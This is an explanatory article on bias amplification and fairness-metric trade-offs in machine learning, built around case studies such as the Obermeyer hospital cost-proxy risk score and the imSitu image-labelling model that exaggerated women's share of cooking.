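# Bias amplification in machine learning, and the gap between intended and measured fairness

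## What bias amplification is, and how a system can miss its own fairness aim

Bias amplification is the tendency of some machine-learning models to produce results that are more unequal between groups of people than the data they learned from. A model applies patterns from past examples to new cases, so unequal data will usually produce unequal results. Amplification refers only to the inequality that the model adds. The term comes from 2017 work on software that labels what people in photographs are doing, according to the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024). A different problem arises when a system built to meet a standard of fairness fails to meet it in use. The two problems can occur together, but either can also occur alone.

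Suppose a firm's managers have rated 60% of past male applicants and 40% of past female applicants as suitable, and the firm trains a model on those ratings to shortlist applicants. If the model shortlists 60% of men and 40% of women, it reproduces the 20-point gap in its data. If it shortlists 70% of men and 30% of women, it amplifies the bias by doubling the gap to 40 points. Suppose the firm has also promised on its website that men and women will reach the shortlist at equal rates. It would break that promise with either model, even the one that didn't widen the gap, and with a third model that halved the gap to 10 points. A firm that had made no such promise could use the 70/30 model without missing a stated aim, but the model would amplify the bias just as much.

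Sex is the protected attribute here, the characteristic used to compare groups. The percentages are selection rates, meaning the share of each group that receives a given decision.

### Amplification compared with what?

The simplest definition of bias amplification is the gap between groups in a model's predictions minus the gap in its training data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners' work, uses this definition. A positive result means the model amplifies the gap, a result near zero means it preserves the gap, and a negative result means it shrinks or even reverses the gap. By this measure, the 70/30 hiring model scores plus 20 points. Other formulas sometimes give different results, but all of them measure a difference from some baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result.

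Most researchers use the training data as the baseline for measuring bias amplification. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) says that a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions for some groups at a higher rate than expected from the training statistics. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) says that a model does so when it predicts classes with a greater disparity than "the underlying ground truth". The two definitions mean the same thing if the data are a faithful sample of the world.

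Recorded labels are often inaccurate. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, therefore judge a model against the construct, the quality that matters for the decision and that the label only stands in for. If the managers' ratings in the 60/40 hiring example were accurate, the model amplifies nothing. If men and women were in fact equally suitable and the managers marked women down, the same outputs amplify disparity by the full 20 points. Someone who holds parity as an ideal will object to the gap in either case.

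We can't tell from the ratings alone which case holds, because nobody recorded suitability itself. Yeom and Tschantz argue that this explains much of the disagreement about fairness tests. Two people who agree that a model should not amplify disparity may still want different tests. Someone who believes the groups are truly equal should ask for equal selection rates, while someone who trusts the records should ask for equal error rates. Yeom and Tschantz think neither belief is likely to be true in practice, and they propose a sliding scale between the two.

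The training-data baseline is practical because anyone with the data can calculate it. But a model that shows no amplification against this baseline can still be biased. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* notes that removing amplification reduces a model's bias only to the level already in the training set. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, point out that a model with perfect accuracy has zero amplification by construction. They see this as an advantage because the measure does not conflict with accuracy. They also see it as a limitation because the measure treats the correlations in the data as correct, which makes it less suitable for judging how a system allocates resources.

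*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses "bias" only for a systematic deviation from an intended target, and "fairness" for the moral judgment about whether people are wronged. By these definitions, some biases harm nobody, and engineers introduce others on purpose to offset an existing one.

### When a system misses its stated aim

Bias-intent mismatch is the gap between the fairness aim documented by the people who built or commissioned a system and what the system measurably does. The term is descriptive and has little established use in the research literature. Establishing a mismatch requires a documented aim, a measure, and a population to which the measure can be applied.

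A system can miss its fairness aim even when the software has no bug. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) presents FairDream, a package that detects and corrects disparities between groups. A user can set it to narrow the gap in overall positive rates, the share of each group that gets a "yes". The correction did not equalise these rates, and instead behaved as though its goal were equal error rates. This happened because the method relies on accuracy against the true labels, which pulls each group's positive rate towards its base rate, the frequency of the outcome in that group before any model is applied. The paper defends this behaviour on normative grounds, but the result would still not match the specification of a user who had asked for equal positive rates.

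*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 software practitioners, found that teams define, document and check fairness requirements inconsistently, and often give deadlines or model performance priority over them. If a team never wrote down its fairness aim, an auditor can show that the system is unequal but has no evidence that it missed the aim.

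*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) stresses that fairness metrics are choices, and that a measured gap is a statistical estimate that may not have enough evidence behind it to justify intervening. With 20 men and 20 women, for example, a gap of ten percentage points is a difference of two people.

The population matters because a model's measured fairness can change when the population does, even if the model stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a change in how common the outcome is within each group, with everything else about the groups held constant. A fixed model's error rates are then the same in deployment as in training, but its selection rates can change because they depend on the proportion of positives in each group. A firm could therefore verify equal selection rates on last year's applicants and have unequal rates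 on this year's with the same model.

### Three criteria and their arithmetic

Three measures come up in most disputes about fairness. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires that people who merit a positive decision have the same chance of getting one in each group. The difference in those chances is called the equal opportunity gap. Calibration requires a score to match the actual rate of positives in each group. For example, about 80% of the people in each group who score 0.8 should turn out to be positives.

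Suppose the firm has two groups of 1,000 applicants each, A and B, and somehow knows who is suitable: 500 people in A and 320 in B. Its model gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. The firm shortlists everyone who scores 0.8, which is 500 people in A and 200 in B. The last two columns of the table show what happens if it then adds randomly chosen lower-scoring applicants from B until one of the other criteria holds.

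| | Group A | Group B, same cut-off | Group B, adjusted for demographic parity | Group B, adjusted for equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Shortlisted (selection rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) | 500 (50%) | 680 (68%) |
| Suitable people who reach the shortlist | 400 (80%) | 160 (50%) | 220 (69%) | 256 (80%) |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 80% | 80% | 44% | 38% |
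| Unsuitable people who reach the shortlist | 100 (20%) | 40 (6%) | 280 (41%) | 424 (62%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a single cut-off B's selection rate is 30 points lower than A's, and suitable people in B are much less likely to be selected than suitable people in A. Equalising selection rates still leaves an equal opportunity gap of 11 points. Equalising opportunity raises B's selection rate above A's, and most of the people shortlisted from B are then unsuitable. Neither adjustment changes the scores, so they remain calibrated, but a place on the shortlist no longer means the same thing for the two groups.

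If the base rates differ between groups, no adjustment can make the selection rate, the suitable share of the shortlist and the share of suitable people shortlisted all equal across groups, so long as the shortlist contains anyone suitable. In any group, the selection rate times the suitable share of the shortlist equals the base rate times the share of suitable people shortlisted, because both products give the share of the group that is suitable and shortlisted. For A that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 × 0.8, and for B with the common cut-off it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 × 0.5.

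Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a companion formula for errors:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at any cut-off that gave both groups the same PPV, at least one error rate had to differ between them.

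*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a version of this result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people whose true outcome is positive have the same average score in both groups, and so do people whose true outcome is negative. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is close to true. In the example above, the second condition fails because suitable people average 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Demographic parity is even harder to combine with the other criteria, because it can fail even when prediction is perfect. In the example, a flawless model would shortlist 50% of A and 32% of B.

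Fairness criteria can conflict sharply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a calibrated score, with one threshold for everybody, is applied to two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The predictive values are fairly close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. It suggests choosing the criterion according to the use. Equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look, and equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone. In the COMPAS dispute, critics pointed to unequal error rates and defenders to calibration, and both descriptions were accurate. If a developer promises "fairness" without naming a criterion, a critic can therefore almost always find one that the system fails.

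### Where inequality enters

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, tell a story of two colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. Adding more records of women improves the model, because the original data had too few. The other builds a model to rate job candidates and finds that it rates women lower. Adding more records of women changes nothing, because the model learned from human ratings that already disfavoured women, and the new records had the same bias.

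In the second case, the problem starts with the choice of target variable, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. This is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that isn't measurable, such as grades for a student's "success". Suresh and Guttag call it measurement bias when a proxy fits poorly or fits some groups worse than others. Labelling can also introduce measurement bias. If a company monitors one factory more strictly than another, it will record more errors there, even if the workers are equally careful.

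Representation bias arises in data collection when the sample has too few examples from some group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China. Historical bias remains even with perfect sampling and measurement, because the world the data describe is unequal.

In training, a single model for everyone may fit one group's patterns and miss another's (aggregation bias), and the training objective may widen gaps in performance between groups (learning bias). Shrinking a model to save memory, for instance, tends to reduce accuracy on under-represented cases first, because a small model retains the most frequent patterns. Hall and colleagues found that amplification appears mainly when the group is easier for the model to recognise than the target it is meant to predict. After training, someone picks the threshold that turns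 a score into a decision. When Wang and Russakovsky reset an image model's threshold so that it predicted men as often as they appeared in the data, almost all of the measured amplification vanished.

Evaluation can then hide a system's failures. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so a system could fail them badly and still score well on average. Deployment bias, the last of Suresh and Guttag's seven sources, is a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and the way people use it, as when courts set the length of a sentence using a score for the risk of reoffending. It resembles bias-intent mismatch, but concerns how the system is used rather than a fairness target.

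A measurement of amplification against the training data can detect only changes in bias from training onwards. Bias from a bad target or a skewed sample is already in that baseline, so the measurement doesn't count it as amplification.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data that people later use to retrain or evaluate it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops by what the system's decisions change.

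In a sampling loop, a system's decisions may change who uses it. Speech-recognition products work less well for non-native speakers, some of whom stop using them, so the products collect speech mostly from native speakers and get worse for everyone else. In an individual loop, the decisions change the people themselves, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions. In a feature loop, they change the recorded characteristics that the model takes as inputs. For example, a borrower who gets a loan and repays it earns a higher credit score. In an outcome loop, they change the result before anyone records it, as when a lender predicts a high risk of default and charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The remaining kind, the model loop, affects the data used for retraining. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, so the model has no data on how the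 good candidates it rejected would have performed.

Several feedback loops can run at once, and lending can involve all five types. Sampling and model loops affect representation bias, individual loops affect historical bias, and feature and outcome loops affect measurement bias.

A feedback loop can make bias worse or reduce it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. In one run, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had fallen from 504 people to 89. In another run, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users' recorded clicks kept feeding accurate new information back into the system, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared.

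## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients who should get it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial tool of this kind and found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The tool's makers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, and it did that about equally well for both groups. But American health care spends less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the score underrated black patients' need.

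### What the score was for

Ideally, a programme would enrol the people who would benefit most from it. Nobody can observe that benefit directly, because it is the difference between how a patient fares in the programme and how they would have fared outside it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers build models to predict need. Need isn't recorded as a single quantity, so the developers of this tool used total medical spending over the coming year as a proxy.

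Predicting cost was reasonable in several ways. Sicker people generally receive more care, insurers keep detailed records of what they pay, and the programmes exist partly to save money. It was also common practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

The model used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary-care doctor information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

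### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Outside researchers usually see only a commercial algorithm's output, but here they also had its inputs, its training target and the patients' later health records.

The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with how ill patients were in the year it was predicting. Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier clinical research, the gap in blood pressure alone would correspond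 to a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the gap in blood sugar to a 30% difference.

The researchers ran a simulation to see how this affected access to the programme. They took a white patient just above the cut-off and a black patient just below it, and swapped them if the black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically identified patients who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, which are not available when the prediction is made, so a better model would not necessarily reach 46.5%.

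Comparing selection rates alone would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the score selected them at a higher rate than white patients. But they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and the higher selection rate still fell well short of their need.

Checking the score against its own target, cost, would also have missed the bias. At the median score, black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore close to calibrated for cost, and by that measure it added very little to the disparity already in the spending data. The makers had not explicitly promised racial equality, but if a score is meant to show need, the same score should indicate the same need whatever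 the patient's race.

### How a score can be right about cost and wrong about need

Suppose Anna and Beth each have four equally severe chronic conditions, and full treatment costs $3,000 a year for each condition. Anna lives near a clinic and can easily take time off work. She gets all the treatment she needs, and her insurer pays $12,000. Beth has the same insurance, but she lives two bus rides from the clinic and loses pay when she goes. She gets two-thirds of the treatment she needs, and her insurer pays $8,000.

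A model can predict both women's bills correctly from the previous year's claims. It can do this without data on their race because the appointments that Beth missed already show up as low spending. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, it admits Anna but not Beth.

In this example, a patient's cost is the number of conditions × $3,000 × the share of treatment received. Someone with Beth's access would need six conditions to reach the $12,000 cut-off, while someone with Anna's would need four. Everyone with a score of $12,000 costs $12,000, so the score is perfectly calibrated for cost, but people who get less care are sicker at the same score. A more accurate model would not help Beth, because the prediction of $8,000 was already correct. If one racial group has worse access on average, its members will on average be sicker than other patients with the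 same score.

The hospital's data fit this explanation. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients had annual costs $1,801 lower than white patients. The gap was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

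Insurance had not removed the barriers to care. Poorer patients may lack transport or child care, and race can also affect care directly, through patients' trust in doctors and doctors' perceptions of patients. In one randomised trial, black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was black. The study of the algorithm did not measure how much each of these causes contributed to the spending gap.

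Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions and could have corrected for the score's errors, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%.

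### Predicting what would have happened

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a subtler and more general problem than using cost to stand for illness. Target specification bias arises when the quantity that decision makers want to predict differs from the one that represents it in the data. Tal argues that this is common in medicine because doctors often want to know what would happen under conditions that never held, such as every patient receiving the same treatment, while the data record only what did happen.

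Tal's main example dates from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana was part of a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Caruana's neural network was good at predicting which patients would die. But another model, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This was probably because doctors often sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive.

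The death counts were accurate, but the patients had received different care, and the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone got the same care. Asthmatics looked low-risk because they had received more care than other patients, so a hospital that relied on the model could have denied them the treatment that made them look safe. Unequal care also distorted the cost data, in which black patients looked less needy because they had received less care.

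Tal distinguishes target specification bias from recording errors, such as entering a positive test as negative, and from label bias, such as using a test that misses some cases of a disease. Tal also treats it as broader than proxy bias, in which the target and its stand-in are different kinds of things, like illness and cost. A developer can fix proxy bias by choosing a better label, but target specification bias can remain even with a perfect record of illness, because patients might have been more or less ill if they had all received equal care.

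Collecting more data from the same hospital would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the same treatment policy would have shaped the new records. Equalising a standard error rate between groups would not have exposed it either. Tal looks to metrology, the science of measurement. Physicists define the second using a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. They estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and include the uncertainty when they report its accuracy. Tal proposes that designers of medical models likewise specify what they want to hold equal, investigate how real care differs from that ideal, and report accuracy with a margin of uncertainty.

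This is likely to be harder for a hospital than for a clockmaker. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many causal models can fit the same data, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them. Tal acknowledges that patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about what the target should be. An accuracy figure that depends on an imagined scenario is unreliable if the assumptions behind it are wrong.

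### If every target is a proxy, does the choice matter?

A defender of the cost score could reply that every target is a proxy, because illness has no single correct measure and a count of chronic conditions is itself crude. Tal accepts that all measurement involves proxies in a broad sense, but thinks that using the word so broadly hides the particular problems of substituting one kind of quantity for another, and the remedies for them. Cost also has legitimate uses. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to know what it will spend, and unequal access to care affects that amount.

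Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters for care management by training three new models that differed only in their target. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None used race as an input. The researchers trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

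| Target used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the score to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new group accounted for less of the total spending, almost as much of the avoidable spending, and considerably more of the illness.

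Even an insurer interested only in savings would have had a reason to change the target. Care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. They therefore save money by reducing avoidable costs, and the model trained on total costs was worse at identifying patients with high avoidable costs than the model trained on avoidable costs. All three targets were defensible proxies, but they led to very different decisions about who should get help.

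The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same model structure and inputs but replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

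*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original finding came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's replication largely addresses the concern about relying on a single centre, but it still covered only one algorithm. Obermeyer (2024) testified to the US Senate that the problem affects a family of algorithms in the public and private sectors.

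A count of chronic conditions would not satisfy Tal completely. Only diagnosed conditions enter the records, so people with poor access to doctors may look healthier than they are. Good treatment can also prevent flare-ups, which could make patients who depend on it look as though they don't need it. And the count measures illness, whereas the programme is meant for patients who would benefit from joining.

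### Changes since 2019

The 84% reduction came from an experiment, not from a released version of the product. At the time, Obermeyer and colleagues were setting up an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to develop a better predictor for a future release. Obermeyer and researchers at the University of Chicago also wrote the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* for organisations that use such tools. According to NCQA's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, the playbook advises organisations to put someone in charge of their algorithms, keep an up-to-date inventory of them, document each one's purpose and ideal target, and fix or delete any that are biased. An auditor could then compare the documented ideal target with the target used in training.

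*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the care-management case to study how the choice of risk factors matters when the target is biased. A model's inputs can carry information about access to care as well as health. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have no real relevance to strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care.

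Developers may also be able to catch a bad target before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) tested a tool called AEquity on the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The paper reported that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to find the least biased of the three. Such a tool can help a developer choose only among outcomes that have been recorded.

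*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), by the American health-policy research organisation KFF, describes how a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. Removing race would not have fixed the cost score, which already excluded it.

Obermeyer remains hopeful about AI, and told a US House committee in *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2025) that it could cut costs and improve quality by helping doctors direct treatments to the people who need them. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the 2019 study on the KFF podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

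Micky Tripathi of ONC, the federal office for health information technology, told the health-policy news organisation Tradeoffs that the office began looking into algorithmic bias in the summer of 2021, as evidence from Obermeyer and others mounted. By November 2026, federal requirements were narrowing, according to *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (Runquist, 2026). Runquist urges health-system leaders to demand transparency from vendors, and provides a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it and sample contract clauses. With weaker federal requirements, hospitals that buy a risk score would have to do more of the work of checking what it actually predicts.

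## An image classifier that exaggerated who cooks, and why training does this

The hospital score's bias came from the cost data, and training added very little. In other models, training adds much more. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, tested a model that describes photographs. Women did the cooking in 67% of the cooking images in its training data, but the model labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of the cooking images it described. The simplest explanation is that a model that always gives its most probable answer will exaggerate whatever is common. Later studies found further causes in the way models learn, and showed that developers can sometimes remove amplification without losing accuracy.

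### Who cooks in imSitu

The photographs came from imSitu, a collection of about 125,000 web images. Each image has a table that names the activity and lists who or what fills each role, such as the agent (whoever is doing it). A model has to fill in the table from the image alone. Zhao and colleagues dropped activities that don't centre on people, such as wagging, which left 212 activities and about 60,000 images. They then compared men's and women's shares of the agents in each activity, relying on the annotators' perception of each person's sex.

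They tested the baseline model that came with the dataset. A neural network turns the image into a list of visual features, and a second component scores combinations of activity and role. Because the scoring is joint, the clear parts of an image affect the predictions for the unclear parts. If the scene looks like cooking, the model scores "spatula" higher for a blurred object and "woman" higher for a blurred person.

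On images kept out of training, the model's predictions shifted the split between men and women an average of 5 percentage points further towards the sex that already dominated the activity. Where one sex made up more than 70% of the people doing an activity, the average shift was 7.2 points. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training data but only 12% in the predictions. They were 88% of the people tuning something in the training data and 100% in the predictions. Only 46% of activities showed amplification.

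A similar model trained on MS-COCO, a standard set of images for recognising objects, amplified bias by an average of 3.6 points. It associated knives, forks and spoons more strongly with women than the training data did, and keyboards and computer mice more strongly with men.

Zhao and colleagues mention no fairness aim for either model, so these results show amplification without a bias-intent mismatch. Their correction did have an explicit target of keeping each activity's ratio of men to women within 5 points of its ratio in the training data.

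### Correcting a whole batch at once

The correction changes how the trained model chooses its answers, without changing the model itself. The model first labels a large batch of images. A program then counts the men and women predicted for each activity. If the model has predicted too many women for cooking, the program slightly lowers the score for "woman" in cooking images, and the model labels the whole batch again. This repeats until every activity is within the margin or the program has completed 100 rounds.

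| Test images | Average amplification | Activities or objects outside the 5-point margin | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 4.2 points | 149 of 212 | 24.14% |
| imSitu, corrected | 2.5 points | 102 of 212 | 24.01% |
| MS-COCO, original | 4.0 points | 38 of 66 | 45.40% |
| MS-COCO, corrected | 2.1 points | 16 of 66 | 45.38% |

The correction removed roughly 40% of the amplification on imSitu and nearly half on MS-COCO, with almost no loss of recognition performance. But it missed its target for almost half of the imSitu activities. In cooking images, it reduced the predicted share of women from 84% to 80%, which was still 13 points above their share in the training data.

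The method worked least well on activities that began with little bias. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bias in these cases lies in the images, and the correction adjusts only the scores. The method also needs a large batch of images and assumes that the new images have the same mix of men and women as the old ones.

### Always choosing the likeliest answer

Argmax prediction means always giving the most probable answer. Suppose a model has to label the cook as a woman or a man in 300 photographs, of which 200 show women and 100 show men. In half of the photographs, 100 of women and 50 of men, the cook is clearly visible and the model is always right. In the other half, which has the same split, the cook is turned away and nothing in the picture indicates which label is correct.

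For each unclear photograph, the model's best estimate is a two-in-three chance that the cook is a woman, so it labels all 150 "woman". With the 100 women it identified correctly, that makes 250 out of 300. The model's estimate of how often men cook is accurate, but its labels raise women's share from 67% to 83%, close to the 84% found in imSitu. The match doesn't prove that argmax caused the whole increase in imSitu, but it shows that argmax alone can produce one of that size.

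In this example, all 50 errors are men labelled as women. If the model had also mislabelled 50 women as men, it would have been less accurate but would not have amplified the bias. *BRIDGE the Gap* similarly describes amplification in automated scoring as arising when a model wrongly gives high scores more often to fluent English speakers and wrongly denies them more often to English learners.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, compare argmax with sampling, in which a model chooses each answer with the probability it assigned to that answer. With sampling, the model would label about 100 of the unclear photographs "woman" and 50 "man", keeping the overall share of women at 67%. But it would be guessing which were which, and would get about 83 of the 150 right, compared with 100 under argmax.

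Taori and Hashimoto trained their own model on imSitu and looked at activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the agents. Women averaged 70% of the agents in the data for these activities, but 90% in the first model's predictions, before any retraining on its own output. They also discuss a conjecture, which has some experimental support, that some networks that fit their training data perfectly behave like samplers even though they use argmax. Such networks would avoid this amplification by labeling hard-to-distinguish cases in roughly the same proportions as the training data. Their imSitu model did not behave this way.

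A model can amplify bias even if it is calibrated, meaning its probabilities are right on average. Dong, Schein and colleagues prove in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) that argmax, which picks the most probable label, adds the most bias when the model has no information beyond how common each group is. Argmax also can't inflate any group's share by more than the average probability the model gives to wrong answers.

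They tested this on a commercial database of American voters, which estimates each person's race from information such as name and address and then records the most likely one. Among 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, the database labeled 28.2% fewer as African American than had described themselves that way. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and argmax accounted for the other 11.9.

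Argmax reduced the count of voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states. It inflated the count of Asian voters in Hawaii, where they are the largest group, and of African Americans in Washington, DC. We would expect this if argmax favours whichever group is most common.

### How a two-point gap becomes a hundred-point gap

A cut-off that turns scores into yes-or-no decisions can have the same effect. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. It trains a model on these decisions, with each applicant's sex as the only input. The most accurate score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women.

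Plecko and Bareinboim call the difference between a person's decision (1 or 0) and their score the margin complement. It is +0.49 for each man in the example and −0.49 for each woman. The gap between groups then divides into two parts:

gap in decisions = gap in scores + gap in margin complements

Here, the company's past decisions account for 2 of the 100 points, and the cut-off adds the other 98.

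A cut-off can also reduce a gap. If the scores were 0.55 for women and 0.95 for men, the company would hire everyone, and the 40-point gap in scores would produce no gap in hiring. The result depends on where each group's scores lie relative to the cut-off, so a small gap in scores can be more harmful than a large one.

The paper then traces these gaps to their causes. A person's sex may affect a decision directly or through something else, such as education, and a background factor may also make sex and the decision correlated. Suppose an applicant with a PhD has a 60% chance of being hired and one without has a 10% chance, whatever their sex. If 70% of the men and 50% of the women have PhDs, the company hires 45% of the men and 35% of the women. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would hire every applicant with a PhD and no one else, and the gap would grow from 10 points to 20. The company treats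 equally qualified men and women alike, so the whole increase comes through education.

This analysis assumes that the score is the best possible prediction and that no hidden factor confounds the causes being studied. The score then reproduces the disparities in the real outcomes, and any further disparity must come from the cut-off. If the score is badly trained, these two sources of disparity are harder to separate.

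American discrimination law sometimes allows an employer to use a factor that disadvantages one group if the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim propose splitting this defence into two forms. The weak form would let an employer pass on a disparity that already exists in the outcomes, and the strong form would also let the employer enlarge it with a cut-off. In the PhD example, the weak form would allow the 10-point gap but not the 20-point one.

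### An experiment with artificial groups

In real photographs, a person's sex correlates with clothing, setting and activity, so it is hard to tell what a model relies on. Hall and colleagues therefore created a task whose bias they could control. They took standard datasets of small images, randomly assigned half the categories to a positive class and the rest to a negative class, and trained networks to tell the two classes apart. To create two groups, they inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative.

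In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion has nothing to do with the object in the picture, so a model could ignore it and still do the task. But a model that relied on it would classify too many inverted images as negative. The researchers then varied one factor at a time.

| Factor | Effect on amplification | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
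| Bias in the data | Zero without bias, then generally rising, but zero or negative when group fully determined class | A complete bias has no room to grow |
| Model capacity | High in the smallest models, lowest in the middle, higher again in the largest | Small models rely on the easiest cue, and large ones use it to increase their confidence |
| Amount of training data | Low with very little data, higher with more, then lower again | Models with very little data fail to learn the bias, and models with plenty learn the classes properly |
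| Overconfidence | Only a weak relationship, though both rose together in larger models | Large models tend to be overconfident |
| Training time | Highest early on, then falling, with a slight rise near the end | Models learn the easiest cue first |

Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers made the networks deeper or wider or gave them more data, but amplification went both up and down, so accuracy did not reliably predict amplification.

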